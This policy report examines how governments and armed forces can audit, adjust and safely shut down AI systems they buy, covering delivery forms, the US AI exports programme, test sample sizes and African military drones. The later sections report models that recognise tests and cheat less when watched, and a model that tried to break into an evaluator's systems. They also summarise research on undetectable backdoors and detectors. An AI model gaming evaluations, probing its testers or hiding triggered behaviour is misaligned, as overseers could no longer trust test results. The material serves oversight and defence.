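# Supplying powerful AI to governments and armed forces that cannot oversee it

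## What does it mean to supply AI to someone who cannot oversee it?

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate messages, screen visa applications, analyse drone video and pick out targets. Most buy these systems from companies or receive them from allied states, and the knowledge of how a system works mostly stays with its maker. If the system makes a serious mistake, the ministry or army using it may be unable to find the cause or correct it, and may have no other way of doing the job in the meantime. It is also often unclear who must answer for the damage.

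The *supplier* is the company or state that provides an AI system and usually keeps the knowledge needed to run it. The *recipient* is the government, agency or armed force that receives and uses it. A recipient's *oversight capacity* is the staff, access, money and legal authority it needs to audit the system, adjust it and shut it down safely. This capacity is a matter of degree and varies by system. An air force may have ample capacity to oversee radar software it has run for twenty years but almost none for a language model it bought last spring.

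### Three powers: audit, adjust, shut down

*Auditing* an AI system means testing what it does and checking the supplier's claims about it. A border agency that buys a system to flag visa applications for closer checks might run several thousand old applications through it, count how many honest applicants it flags, and compare the rate across nationalities. To do that, the agency needs the old files, someone who can design the comparison, and a contract that allows the test.

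Suppose the audit finds that the system flags applicants from one region twice as often as their records justify. *Adjusting* a system means changing its settings, training, rules or version, whether to correct such a fault or to suit local needs. The agency could raise the score at which the system flags a file, retrain the system on local records, or go back to last year's version. Under many contracts, only the supplier can do the last two.

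*Safe shutdown* means stopping a system without losing the public or military function that depends on it. Almost any recipient can turn a system off, but the border agency can do so safely only if enough of its officers still know how to process applications by hand, or if a second system is ready to take over. Safe shutdown is much harder for an army that has reorganised its air defence around one supplier's software.

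A recipient can have one of these powers without the others. An agency that can audit an AI system but not adjust it has to wait for the supplier to fix any faults it finds. Without the power to audit, an agency can adjust the system but won't know whether its changes helped.

### Models, weights and updates

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules written by a programmer. During training, software feeds the program a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model. Having the weights does not make the model easy to understand, because they contain no readable explanation of why it flagged one applicant and passed another. Auditors therefore learn most from watching what the model does.

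An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The makers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and usually sell access through a *cloud service*. The model runs in a data centre that the supplier controls, and the customer sends requests and gets answers over a network.

A supplier *updates* a model by replacing its weights, the surrounding software or the standing instructions it follows. An update can fix a fault or introduce one, so an audit's result holds only for the version the auditors tested. On a cloud service, the supplier can make the change overnight, and the recipient may not notice.

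### Four forms of delivery

Who holds the three powers depends heavily on where the system runs. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form of delivery, though a contract can change almost any part of it.

| Form of delivery | Who can audit | Who can adjust | Who can shut down | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the recipient's own machines | The recipient, who can run any test and inspect the weights, though rarely the training data | The recipient, given engineers and chips | The recipient alone; safe if it has kept a fallback | Nothing, unless the recipient reports back |
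| System on isolated recipient machines that the supplier maintains | The recipient can test outputs and keep logs; the supplier usually keeps the weights closed | The supplier's engineers; the recipient decides when to install updates | The recipient can stop it; the supplier can withhold repairs and updates | What its staff see on site, and any logs the recipient hands over |
| Service on the supplier's cloud | The recipient can send queries and study the answers; the supplier can test everything else | The supplier; the recipient gets the settings on offer | Either side, and the supplier can act without the recipient's consent | Account details and volume of use; content too, unless contract or encryption prevents it |
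| Software inside a weapon or camera | The recipient can run field trials; the supplier holds the code | The supplier, through new software versions; the recipient has the operating settings | The recipient, who then loses the use of the device; the supplier too, if the device has a network link and a remote cut-off | Nothing from an offline device; possibly location, logs or images from a connected one |

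A supplier usually sees less of how a system is used as the recipient gains more control over it. A supplier that runs the service can notice some kinds of misuse and act on them, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. It cannot do this once a customer has the model's weights on the customer's own machines.

Oversight is difficult when AI runs on isolated machines, which armed forces often want for secrecy, because the supplier cannot see how the recipient uses the system and the recipient cannot look inside the model. After an accident, each side has only part of the evidence, so both must cooperate to establish the cause. A disconnected weapon with sealed software has the same problem.

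### Why a recipient cannot oversee

The table covers technical control, which a recipient may have formally but be unable to use. A recipient can fail to oversee the AI because it lacks the skill, the access or the will.

A recipient lacks skill when nobody on its staff can design a test, read the result or retrain a model. The remedies are training, money and outside auditors, perhaps shared by several small states. These remedies work slowly, and a government can train people for two years and then lose them to the supplier, which pays better.

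Other recipients have competent people but lack access to the system because of secrecy or the contract. More training does not solve this. They need inspection rights, logs, advance notice of updates, or a copy of the weights held by a third party both sides trust. The time to get these is before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

Other recipients could oversee the system but would rather not. A security service that uses a system to track the government's opponents may be content with what the system does. A minister who bought an expensive product may not want a report on its error rate. Training and access do not help in these cases and can do harm, since a better-trained security service will track opponents better. Any remedy has to come from outside the agency, through courts, parliaments, conditions that the exporting state attaches to the sale, or a supplier's refusal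 to sell.

In practice, the causes overlap. A ministry without skilled staff may sign a contract that gives it no inspection rights because nobody there knew to ask for them. Officials can also pass off a lack of will as a lack of skill, so that they can later claim they could not have known. Offering a free outside audit and seeing whether the recipient accepts is a rough way to tell the two apart, although some armed forces would refuse out of a genuine need for secrecy.

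Several of the best-documented disputes between suppliers and state customers involve the US Department of War and Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. These disputes are useful evidence about access and contract terms. A weaker government should probably expect terms at least as tight, because it has less to bargain with. It also has a shortage of skill, and the two cases offer little evidence about the effects of that shortage because neither customer is short of engineers.

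### The American export programme

US policy now promotes the supply of complete AI systems to other countries. The stated purpose of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (23 July 2025) includes worldwide adoption of "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme. The department launched it on the deadline, 21 October, according to *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

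The American AI Exports Program is now called the American SI Exports Program, though only the word has changed. In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Some agencies still write "AI", and AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

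What the programme promotes is the *full-stack package*, a single offer that combines chips, data systems, models, security and applications. It has five required layers, which the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* page describes in plain words:

1. hardware, meaning data centres, cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking;
2. the tools that collect, clean, label and prepare data;
3. the models themselves, large or specialised;
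4. security for the models, the data and the infrastructure;
5. applications, the finished products that put AI to a real use.

The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, set out the detailed rules in April in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The call's examples of applications include defence, law and government administration, as well as farming and health care. Companies apply as a consortium under an American "anchor member". A "pre-set" consortium must be able to deliver all five layers, but it does not need a prospective buyer, and a buyer may later take only some of the layers.

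Most of the conditions concern who owns the technology. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American hardware if 51 percent of it, by value, is American. The model's owner must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled, with case-by-case exceptions for a foreign "national champion" selling in its own country. The consortium cannot include any member, subcontractor or local partner from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

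The call contains little about oversight. The International Trade Administration requires applicants to outline who will build, own, run, deliver and maintain the package, and to mention any cloud or managed service. This is useful because it determines which row of the table a buyer will fall into. Workforce training and capacity-building are optional items, as are letters of intent and descriptions of local partners. In most cases, applicants also do not have to name the local firms that would install and maintain the system.

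The Commerce Department judges a proposal on four things: compliance with the programme's rules, the policy goals of the executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. The grounds for rejection in its *FAQs* match these four. National security here includes end uses and end users, so officials may well ask who will get a system and what for. But a consortium can win approval without explaining how the buyer would test, correct or stop the system. This omission is understandable, since a pre-set consortium has no particular buyer yet and nobody can assess the staff of an unknown ministry. The call, however, provides no later stage for that assessment. Nothing prevents a consortium from offering training or inspection rights, and a buyer who knows to ask for them may get them.

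Commerce received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, counts 19 anchor companies behind them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake; several lead more than one consortium. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and other customers from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Selection brings this support but no contract, and Commerce's announcements do not give the number of systems that foreign governments have received through the programme.

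The software company Salesforce offers one such package. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and other companies' models, over Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure. A ministry that bought this package would be a cloud customer, able to query the agents and use the available settings. The rest of the power to audit and adjust would lie with Salesforce and, for the other companies' models, with those companies.

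A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and supply only the layers it requires. Outside critics want changes to the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, object to using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Washington think tank IFP, favours packages that address partners' worries about sovereignty and privacy, for instance by placing infrastructure inside the partner's country.

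Very large amounts of chips also go abroad outside the programme's packages. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal with Qatar that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors. A state with its own chips can run weights on its own machines, so such a deal may give it more forms of delivery to choose from.

New export rules are likely to have the opposite effect in some countries. Also from November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting duties. The bureau, Commerce's export-control office, wants to stop the diversion of chips and their remote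 use by companies from China and other embargoed countries. But the rules will probably also make it easier for a ministry in Jakarta to rent computing from an American company than to buy its own chips, and renting leaves it with less control.

### Chinese suppliers and open weights

One of the programme's declared aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and the main rival is China. Chinese companies also sell hosted services, which put a recipient in much the same position as an American cloud does. They make the strongest open-weight models too, which trail the best closed models by some months. That lag hardly matters for screening visa applications, but it might for defending a military network.

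A government that downloads a model's weights still needs chips, engineers and people who can test the model, and it may have no supplier to call when something breaks. Many governments will therefore pay a company to run the model for them, and that company becomes the supplier. The American programme allows this arrangement. A package may include an open-weight model from a foreign developer, as long as the developer is not from a country of concern and a qualifying American-owned company handles deployment, integration, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), security and support. The buyer then depends on its supplier to change the model, even though anyone can download it.

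## What can a recipient test for itself?

A government that cannot change a model without its supplier can still measure how often the model goes wrong. A small team could learn a lot about a visa-screening system in a few weeks. It would learn much less about a weapon whose maker promises one failure in 100,000 uses, because no army could run enough field trials to check that rate.

### An audit, step by step

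A recipient should first get the supplier's claims in writing, in a form that a test could prove wrong. "Flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest applicants who write in French or Arabic" is testable because it gives the error, the rate and the conditions, while "highly accurate" is too vague to test. The agency should also ask which version the supplier tested, and on how many cases. This work requires a visa officer who knows which mistakes matter, a statistician, and a lawyer who can put the claims into the contract, but no computing. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (Arguello) offers five governance questions for military buyers to ask before signing.

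Next, the agency needs access to the system it will use, with the same version and settings, rather than a demonstration copy. One or two engineers can write the scripts that send thousands of test cases to the system and store its answers. A cloud service runs on the supplier's machines, so the agency can test it with an ordinary computer and a budget for queries. Running a large open-weight model in-house requires a server full of advanced chips and somewhere to house it. Africa has only 2 percent of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank.

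Building local test cases is usually the slowest part. The agency draws old applications at random from every office and language, and two officers decide each one separately without seeing the original decision. A third officer settles disagreements. If the agency instead treated past decisions as the right answers, it would only measure how well the system copies its officers, including their prejudices. The agency should also keep the cases away from the supplier's developers, who could otherwise tune the system to pass them. This is harder on a cloud service, where every test case passes through the supplier's machines, so the contract has to forbid the supplier from keeping the cases or training on them.

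The agency then sets a pass mark and runs the cases. It should test its staff as well as the software, because people tend to defer to a computer's decision over their own evidence. *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, from the Institute for Security Studies, makes this point about drones whose operators must approve each attack. An agency can measure this deference by planting some wrong flags in a trial and counting how many its officers overrule.

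The agency has to test again after every update, and the contract should require the supplier to announce each one. The agency can save effort by running the old cases through both versions and checking only the answers that changed. This catches faults the update introduced in those cases but misses faults in kinds of case the old set lacks, so each round of testing also needs some new cases.

### What each level of access can establish

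A tester with *black-box access* can only query a system and read its answers. That is enough to estimate a failure rate, compare how the system treats applicants of different nationalities, or see whether a new version behaves differently. It gives little idea of why the system fails, and none of how it would treat an untried input. The tester therefore cannot rule out a rare fault, let alone a feature that someone has hidden on purpose.

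*White-box access* means the recipient can also inspect the model's weights and internals. A recipient with the weights can freeze one version and compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that nobody has altered it. Specialists can retrain a copy to find out what the model can do when it no longer refuses requests. They can also read some of the internal signals that accompany an answer. Few ministries employ researchers who can do this work, and the signals are still hard to interpret.

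A supplier can also offer access between these two by sharing logs, its own test records and the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, while keeping the weights. Most recipients would gain more from these than from the weights, because they have nobody who can study weights.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the access that employees have. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, says that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on its model. The second point matters most to a recipient, because even thorough tests of a delivered model will not show a ministry whether the supplier watches for misuse or how quickly it reacts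 to an alarm. Few ministries could demand to place evaluators inside the supplier to find out.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough cases without a failure to bring that chance down to 5 percent. For small *p*, this takes about ln(20)/*p* cases, or roughly 3/*p*.

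The table applies this rule to four claims. The last column assumes that a person needs two minutes to check each result.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests, one condition | Clean tests, five conditions | Hours of checking, one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 | 10,000 |

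The five conditions might be desert by day, desert by night, forest, town and heavy rain. Passing every test in the desert is no evidence of how the system will perform in the forest, so each condition needs its own 3,000 tests. If the supplier updates the system every month, a recipient that repeats all the tests after each update will run 180,000 a year.

For office software, the smaller numbers are manageable. Two officers could check 3,000 visa results in less than two weeks, but one person would need five or six years to check 300,000.

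Field trials are far slower. An army that ran 20 realistic trials a day would need 150 days to test a claim of 1 in 1,000, and 41 years to test a claim of 1 in 100,000. Combat does not provide enough cases either. The monitoring group ACLED counted 1,003 drone strikes in Sudan's war from April 2023 to January 2026, according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation. That is about a third of the 3,000 cases needed to test the 1 in 1,000 claim, and the strikes came from both sides and several types of aircraft. Simulation can easily produce hundreds of thousands of cases, but someone then has to show that the simulator resembles the country.

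The rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. Even a system ten times better will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. A contract should therefore specify what happens after a failure. If the tester allows one failure, the test needs about 4,700 cases to give the same confidence.

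The calculation makes two assumptions that are often false in practice. The first is that the test cases are independent, but 3,000 video frames of the same lorry are closer to one test than to 3,000. The second is that the test cases resemble those the system will encounter in use, which an enemy can deliberately change. Once enemy soldiers learn which camouflage fools a drone, they will all use it, and the failure rate from the trials will no longer apply.

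### Why a supplier's tests may not carry over

A supplier usually tests its systems in the places and languages its engineers know. Suppose a company tests a transcription system on phone calls, 95 percent of them in standard Arabic and 5 percent in a regional dialect. The system gets 0.5 percent of the standard calls and 10 percent of the dialect calls wrong. The company can truthfully report an overall error rate of about 1 percent, but a police force in a region where everyone speaks the dialect will see a rate of 10 percent. Similarly, a face-matching system may confuse people more often if its training data included few faces like theirs, and a thermal camera that easily finds a warm body against cold ground can lose it against hot sand.

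Even if a system's error rates stay the same in a new country, its flags may be less reliable there. Suppose a system catches every fraudulent visa application and wrongly flags 1 honest applicant in 1,000. In a country where 1 application in 100 is fraudulent, about nine flags in ten are right. In a country where only 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, about ten flags in eleven fall on honest people. Officers who trust the system equally in both countries will do much more harm in the second.

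Test scores can fail to match real use even when one company measures both and differences in dialect or terrain play no part. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six had lower success rates in the tests, which made them look worse than they were, but a buyer's tests could make a model look better than it is.

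Ready-made local tests are scarce. In June, the UK's AI Security Institute published a five-language benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for sets of tests in more than 25 African languages. Until such tests exist, most ministries will have to write their own.

### AI-enabled weapons in Africa

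In *Toward Verifiable Controls on AI-Enabled Weapons in Africa*, George Gor of the nonprofit The Future Society and Kofi Yeboah of Mozilla argue that African armed forces already have to rely on claims they cannot check. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the policy brief in August 2026, and The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises its argument. Buyers depend on suppliers' word about how a weapon identifies targets, when it holds fire, and whether its safeguards are still active. If those claims are wrong, civilians and the buyer's own soldiers may die, and the state may be unable to investigate. Existing controls on arms transfers do not require independent verification of these functions.

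In 2025, 49 African states supported a United Nations resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, but The Future Society notes that their commitments do not specify what evidence a supplier must provide or when a buyer should suspend a system. To remedy this, its brief proposes shared procurement terms and regional testing.

The brief cites a count of 167 uncrewed aircraft systems with autonomous features, acquired by the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and 2024, to show that the problem already exists. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues published the count in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025), using the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for deliveries, and manufacturers' websites and defence media for each model's features. Turkey supplied 78 of the aircraft and China 53.

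The number is a poor measure of how many weapons choose their own targets. The largest group, 64 Turkish Bayraktar TB-2s, is on the list because the aircraft can taxi, take off, land and cruise by themselves. Oyewole and colleagues describe another 37, all Chinese, as primarily remotely piloted. Only five aircraft have specifications that clearly mention recognising targets or carrying out strikes autonomously: one Turkish Aksungur in Chad and four Chinese WJ-700s in Algeria. Automatic landing is still worth testing, because a fault can destroy an aircraft and kill people nearby, but this is a different danger from a fault in target recognition.

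The count also leaves out the Kargu-2, the small Turkish attack drone used in the best-known African case. A United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces used it in 2020, and that its makers or users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. Outsiders did not know of the purchase until the panel found it. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that at least 31 African countries have acquired thousands of uncrewed aircraft over two decades. Most of those purchases are not included in the 167.

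The researchers had to use manufacturers' descriptions and press reports to find out what the aircraft can do, and a ministry buying them may have little else. A later software update could add target recognition to an aircraft that the ministry bought as remotely piloted, and a list based on the original specification would not show the change.

Armies have long used live-fire trials to test weapons whose electronics they could not inspect, and this remains a reasonable approach for a missile with fixed software. It works less well for software that changes after delivery and whose errors depend on the surroundings. Richer buyers have not settled how to handle this either. SIPRI (2026) finds that states are trying various ways to get assurance that military AI is lawful, safe and reliable, while under pressure to buy it faster.

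### Models that recognise a test

General-purpose AI models increasingly recognise tests. This affects even the strongest testers, and more test cases and better access do not solve it. The models often remark that they are in an evaluation and guess at its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen note, and occasionally they change their behaviour in response. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will be too favourable, and 300,000 clean tests could all share that bias. Monitoring is getting harder too, because several of the properties it depends on are weakening, according to pre-release tests of models reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

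A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave models from the AI company Anthropic a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

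Hsu and Arnesen, however, found no significant change when they told a model only that it was being evaluated. Performance changed when they also told it the test's purpose, in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose they gave was right or wrong. The two findings may be compatible, since the line in the Fable experiment revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, testers should worry less about a model detecting a test than about it guessing what the test is for.

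White-box access helps because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its answer or its reasoning. Anthropic's investigators read internal signals during audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A customer could not tell from the 43 percent figure whether to trust the model less.

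Recipients of open-weight models face the same difficulty. The testing firm Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning text that the scenario was probably fictional. A recipient that can read this text can easily check it for such remarks as a first step, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

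The problem does not affect the image classifier in a drone, which cannot detect a test and works the same way in a trial as on any other flight. For a language model that reads visa files, a tester can use real applications in their original form and compare the results with logs from daily work. Agents that act over many steps are the hardest to test, because a ministry's entire network is difficult to imitate convincingly. They can also interfere with the test. When AISI gave one model a hacking task that an error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

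### Which states have a public testing body?

Britain's AISI is probably the best-known public tester of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Since its creation in 2023, it has studied more than 30 of them, some before release. In 2025, Segun and colleagues listed similar institutes in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, and Australia now has one too. All of these except the United States are recipients to some extent, since their governments use American models, but they are also rich.

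In 2025 Africa had no such institute. Its computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, would be a natural place to start, but only 26.8 percent of the states that Segun and colleagues measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Setting up an institute would not be enough, because one that tests chatbots may lack both the clearance and the skill to test a weapon, and developers have less reason to give early access to a small country's testers than to Britain's.

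States without an institute can use some of the others' work. AISI has released part of its testing software for anyone to use, and it has an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings. Published results can help a ministry decide which models to consider, but they cannot replace the local test cases because they do not cover the ministry's own settings, language or files.

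Neighbouring states could also share a testing body. Gor and Yeboah point to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for pooled verification. African universities are starting to pool computing through the African Compute Initiative, which a speaker announced at a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*. Sharing makes sense for visa software, hospital systems and language tests, but it is harder for weapons because an army may not want testers from a neighbouring state to learn when its drones fail.

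An opinion article on the business news site Zawya argues that African governments buy AI systems they cannot audit, and that this weakness is political rather than technical. That is largely right for much office software. A university statistician, two engineers and a few experienced visa officers could run the 3,000-case audit without a national institute, if a minister ordered it and the contract allowed it. For targeting systems and general-purpose agents, a state with the political will would still lack realistic trials, enough specialists, and a reliable way to tell whether a model had recognised the test.

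## Can a recipient tell whether the supplier has left a hidden way in?

Someone could build a visa system that passes an audit of 3,000 cases without a mistake but still approves anyone whose form contains a certain phrase.

A *backdoor* is a hidden feature that gives someone access to a system or changes its behaviour on a secret signal. In public disputes the word covers four things, and an inspection that would expose one can miss the others.

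| What people mean by "backdoor" | Evidence that would reveal it | What a clean inspection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour in a model | An input that reliably sets it off, or the supplier's training records | Every signal that nobody tried |
| Remote access in hardware or firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) | Laboratory study of the chip and its firmware, and recordings of what an isolated device tries to send | Functions that stay silent until someone activates them |
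| An undisclosed maintenance channel | Network logs, a search for modems and SIM cards, and a list of support accounts to compare with the contract | Channels that a later update opens |
| Legal power to make the supplier hand over data | The statutes of the supplier's home state, and records of the demands it receives | Demands that the law keeps secret |

Disconnecting a system from outside networks blocks most remote access and maintenance channels, but hidden behaviour in a model can still be triggered by a signal in the ordinary files that the agency feeds to the system every day.

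A legal power is the easiest of the four to establish because most of the statutes are public, although no technical test can find one. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A supplier can therefore truthfully deny having built a backdoor and still have to hand over a customer's files. This is a good reason to run a model on the recipient's own machines, so that the supplier never receives the files.

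### The undetectability theorem

The best-known theoretical result, on hidden behaviour in models, comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on files it kept back. But the company holds a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application. Could the bank discover this by examining the model?

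The bank could not tell with black-box access. By the theorem, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. An efficient tester is one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If the assumption holds, the bank gains nothing by running 3 million tests instead of 3,000.

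Goldwasser and colleagues prove a much narrower result for white-box access. In two kinds of simple network, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can do no better than guess whether there is a backdoor. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other relies on a different problem that computer scientists believe is hard.

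Both networks have a single hidden layer between input and output, so the white-box theorem does not apply to large language models, which have dozens of layers. The theorem also does not show that every backdoor is well hidden, or that any supplier has planted one. It covers only what a tester can learn from the model itself, so a former employee, a leaked email or a suspicious run of approvals could still expose the company.

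*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, an outsider without the key could fool the model more effectively than the owner could with it. The paper's theorem removes this weakness and extends to a class of deep networks. Given one input, a trainer with the secret can produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, as if a face-matching system took two strangers for one person. Nobody without the secret can feasibly find such a pair.

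In their construction, the honest and backdoored models are so statistically similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. If the statistical distance between them is ε, and a tester receives one or the other with equal chance, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.1, that is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. A 2024 result does apply to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical.

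A customer could instead ask the trainer to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this takes considerably more computing than honest training alone. It also suits a customer who knows which procedure to demand and lacks only the computing power, but a ministry buying a finished model is usually paying for expertise it lacks.

A recipient has a better chance against backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of corrupted training examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if such labels can teach a model to recognise a secret signal, a defender with the weights can learn to recognise it too, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), no backdoor both worked and resisted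 reconstruction. But the defender must first obtain examples of the signal, which an unsuspecting ministry does not have. A supplier that controls the whole training process can also use methods other than corrupted labels.

### How well do detectors work?

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, in models much smaller than the best commercial ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. In one round on language models, four teams' best detectors rated every backdoored model as more likely to have a backdoor than every clean one. The evaluators then tried these detectors on a small set of models whose backdoors worked less reliably, though such backdoors are still useful to an attacker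 who can try them many times. The detectors' performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly the level of guessing.

The programme also found that clean models can learn false shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these much like planted backdoors. These shortcuts also set off false alarms, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of sabotage. Even after finding a real backdoor, the teams could reduce its effect but could not be certain they had removed it completely.

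Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that needs only a model's files and no advance knowledge of the signal. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that corrupted them. The scanner extracts fragments of these examples and checks which ones change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response to the signal, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could be as high as 21 percent by the 95 percent rule used for failure rates.

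Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner cannot examine a model that the customer reaches only through a cloud service, and that it is less reliable when the signal leads to varied responses, such as different pieces of insecure code. The paper recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence among several.

Suppose a ministry believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model contains a backdoor of the type the scanner handles best. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1 in 75. This reduction is useful, but it does not apply to other types of backdoor, and a supplier that knows about the scanner has good reason to use one of those instead.

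Incomplete findings can also help an auditor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to one backdoored model's secret trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with more information, because they knew the hidden behaviour and only had to find its trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

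A model can also have a hidden tendency that needs no secret phrase to trigger it, such as favouring one country in disputes. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model, and was allowed ten guesses per run, identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent.

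Tools that inspected the models' internals did worse than the best prompting tools, which is encouraging for recipients without the weights. But the investigator knew that every model was hiding something. A ministry would not know this about its own model, so if it found nothing, it could not tell whether there was nothing to find or its audit was too weak.

### Slanted answers and unsafe code

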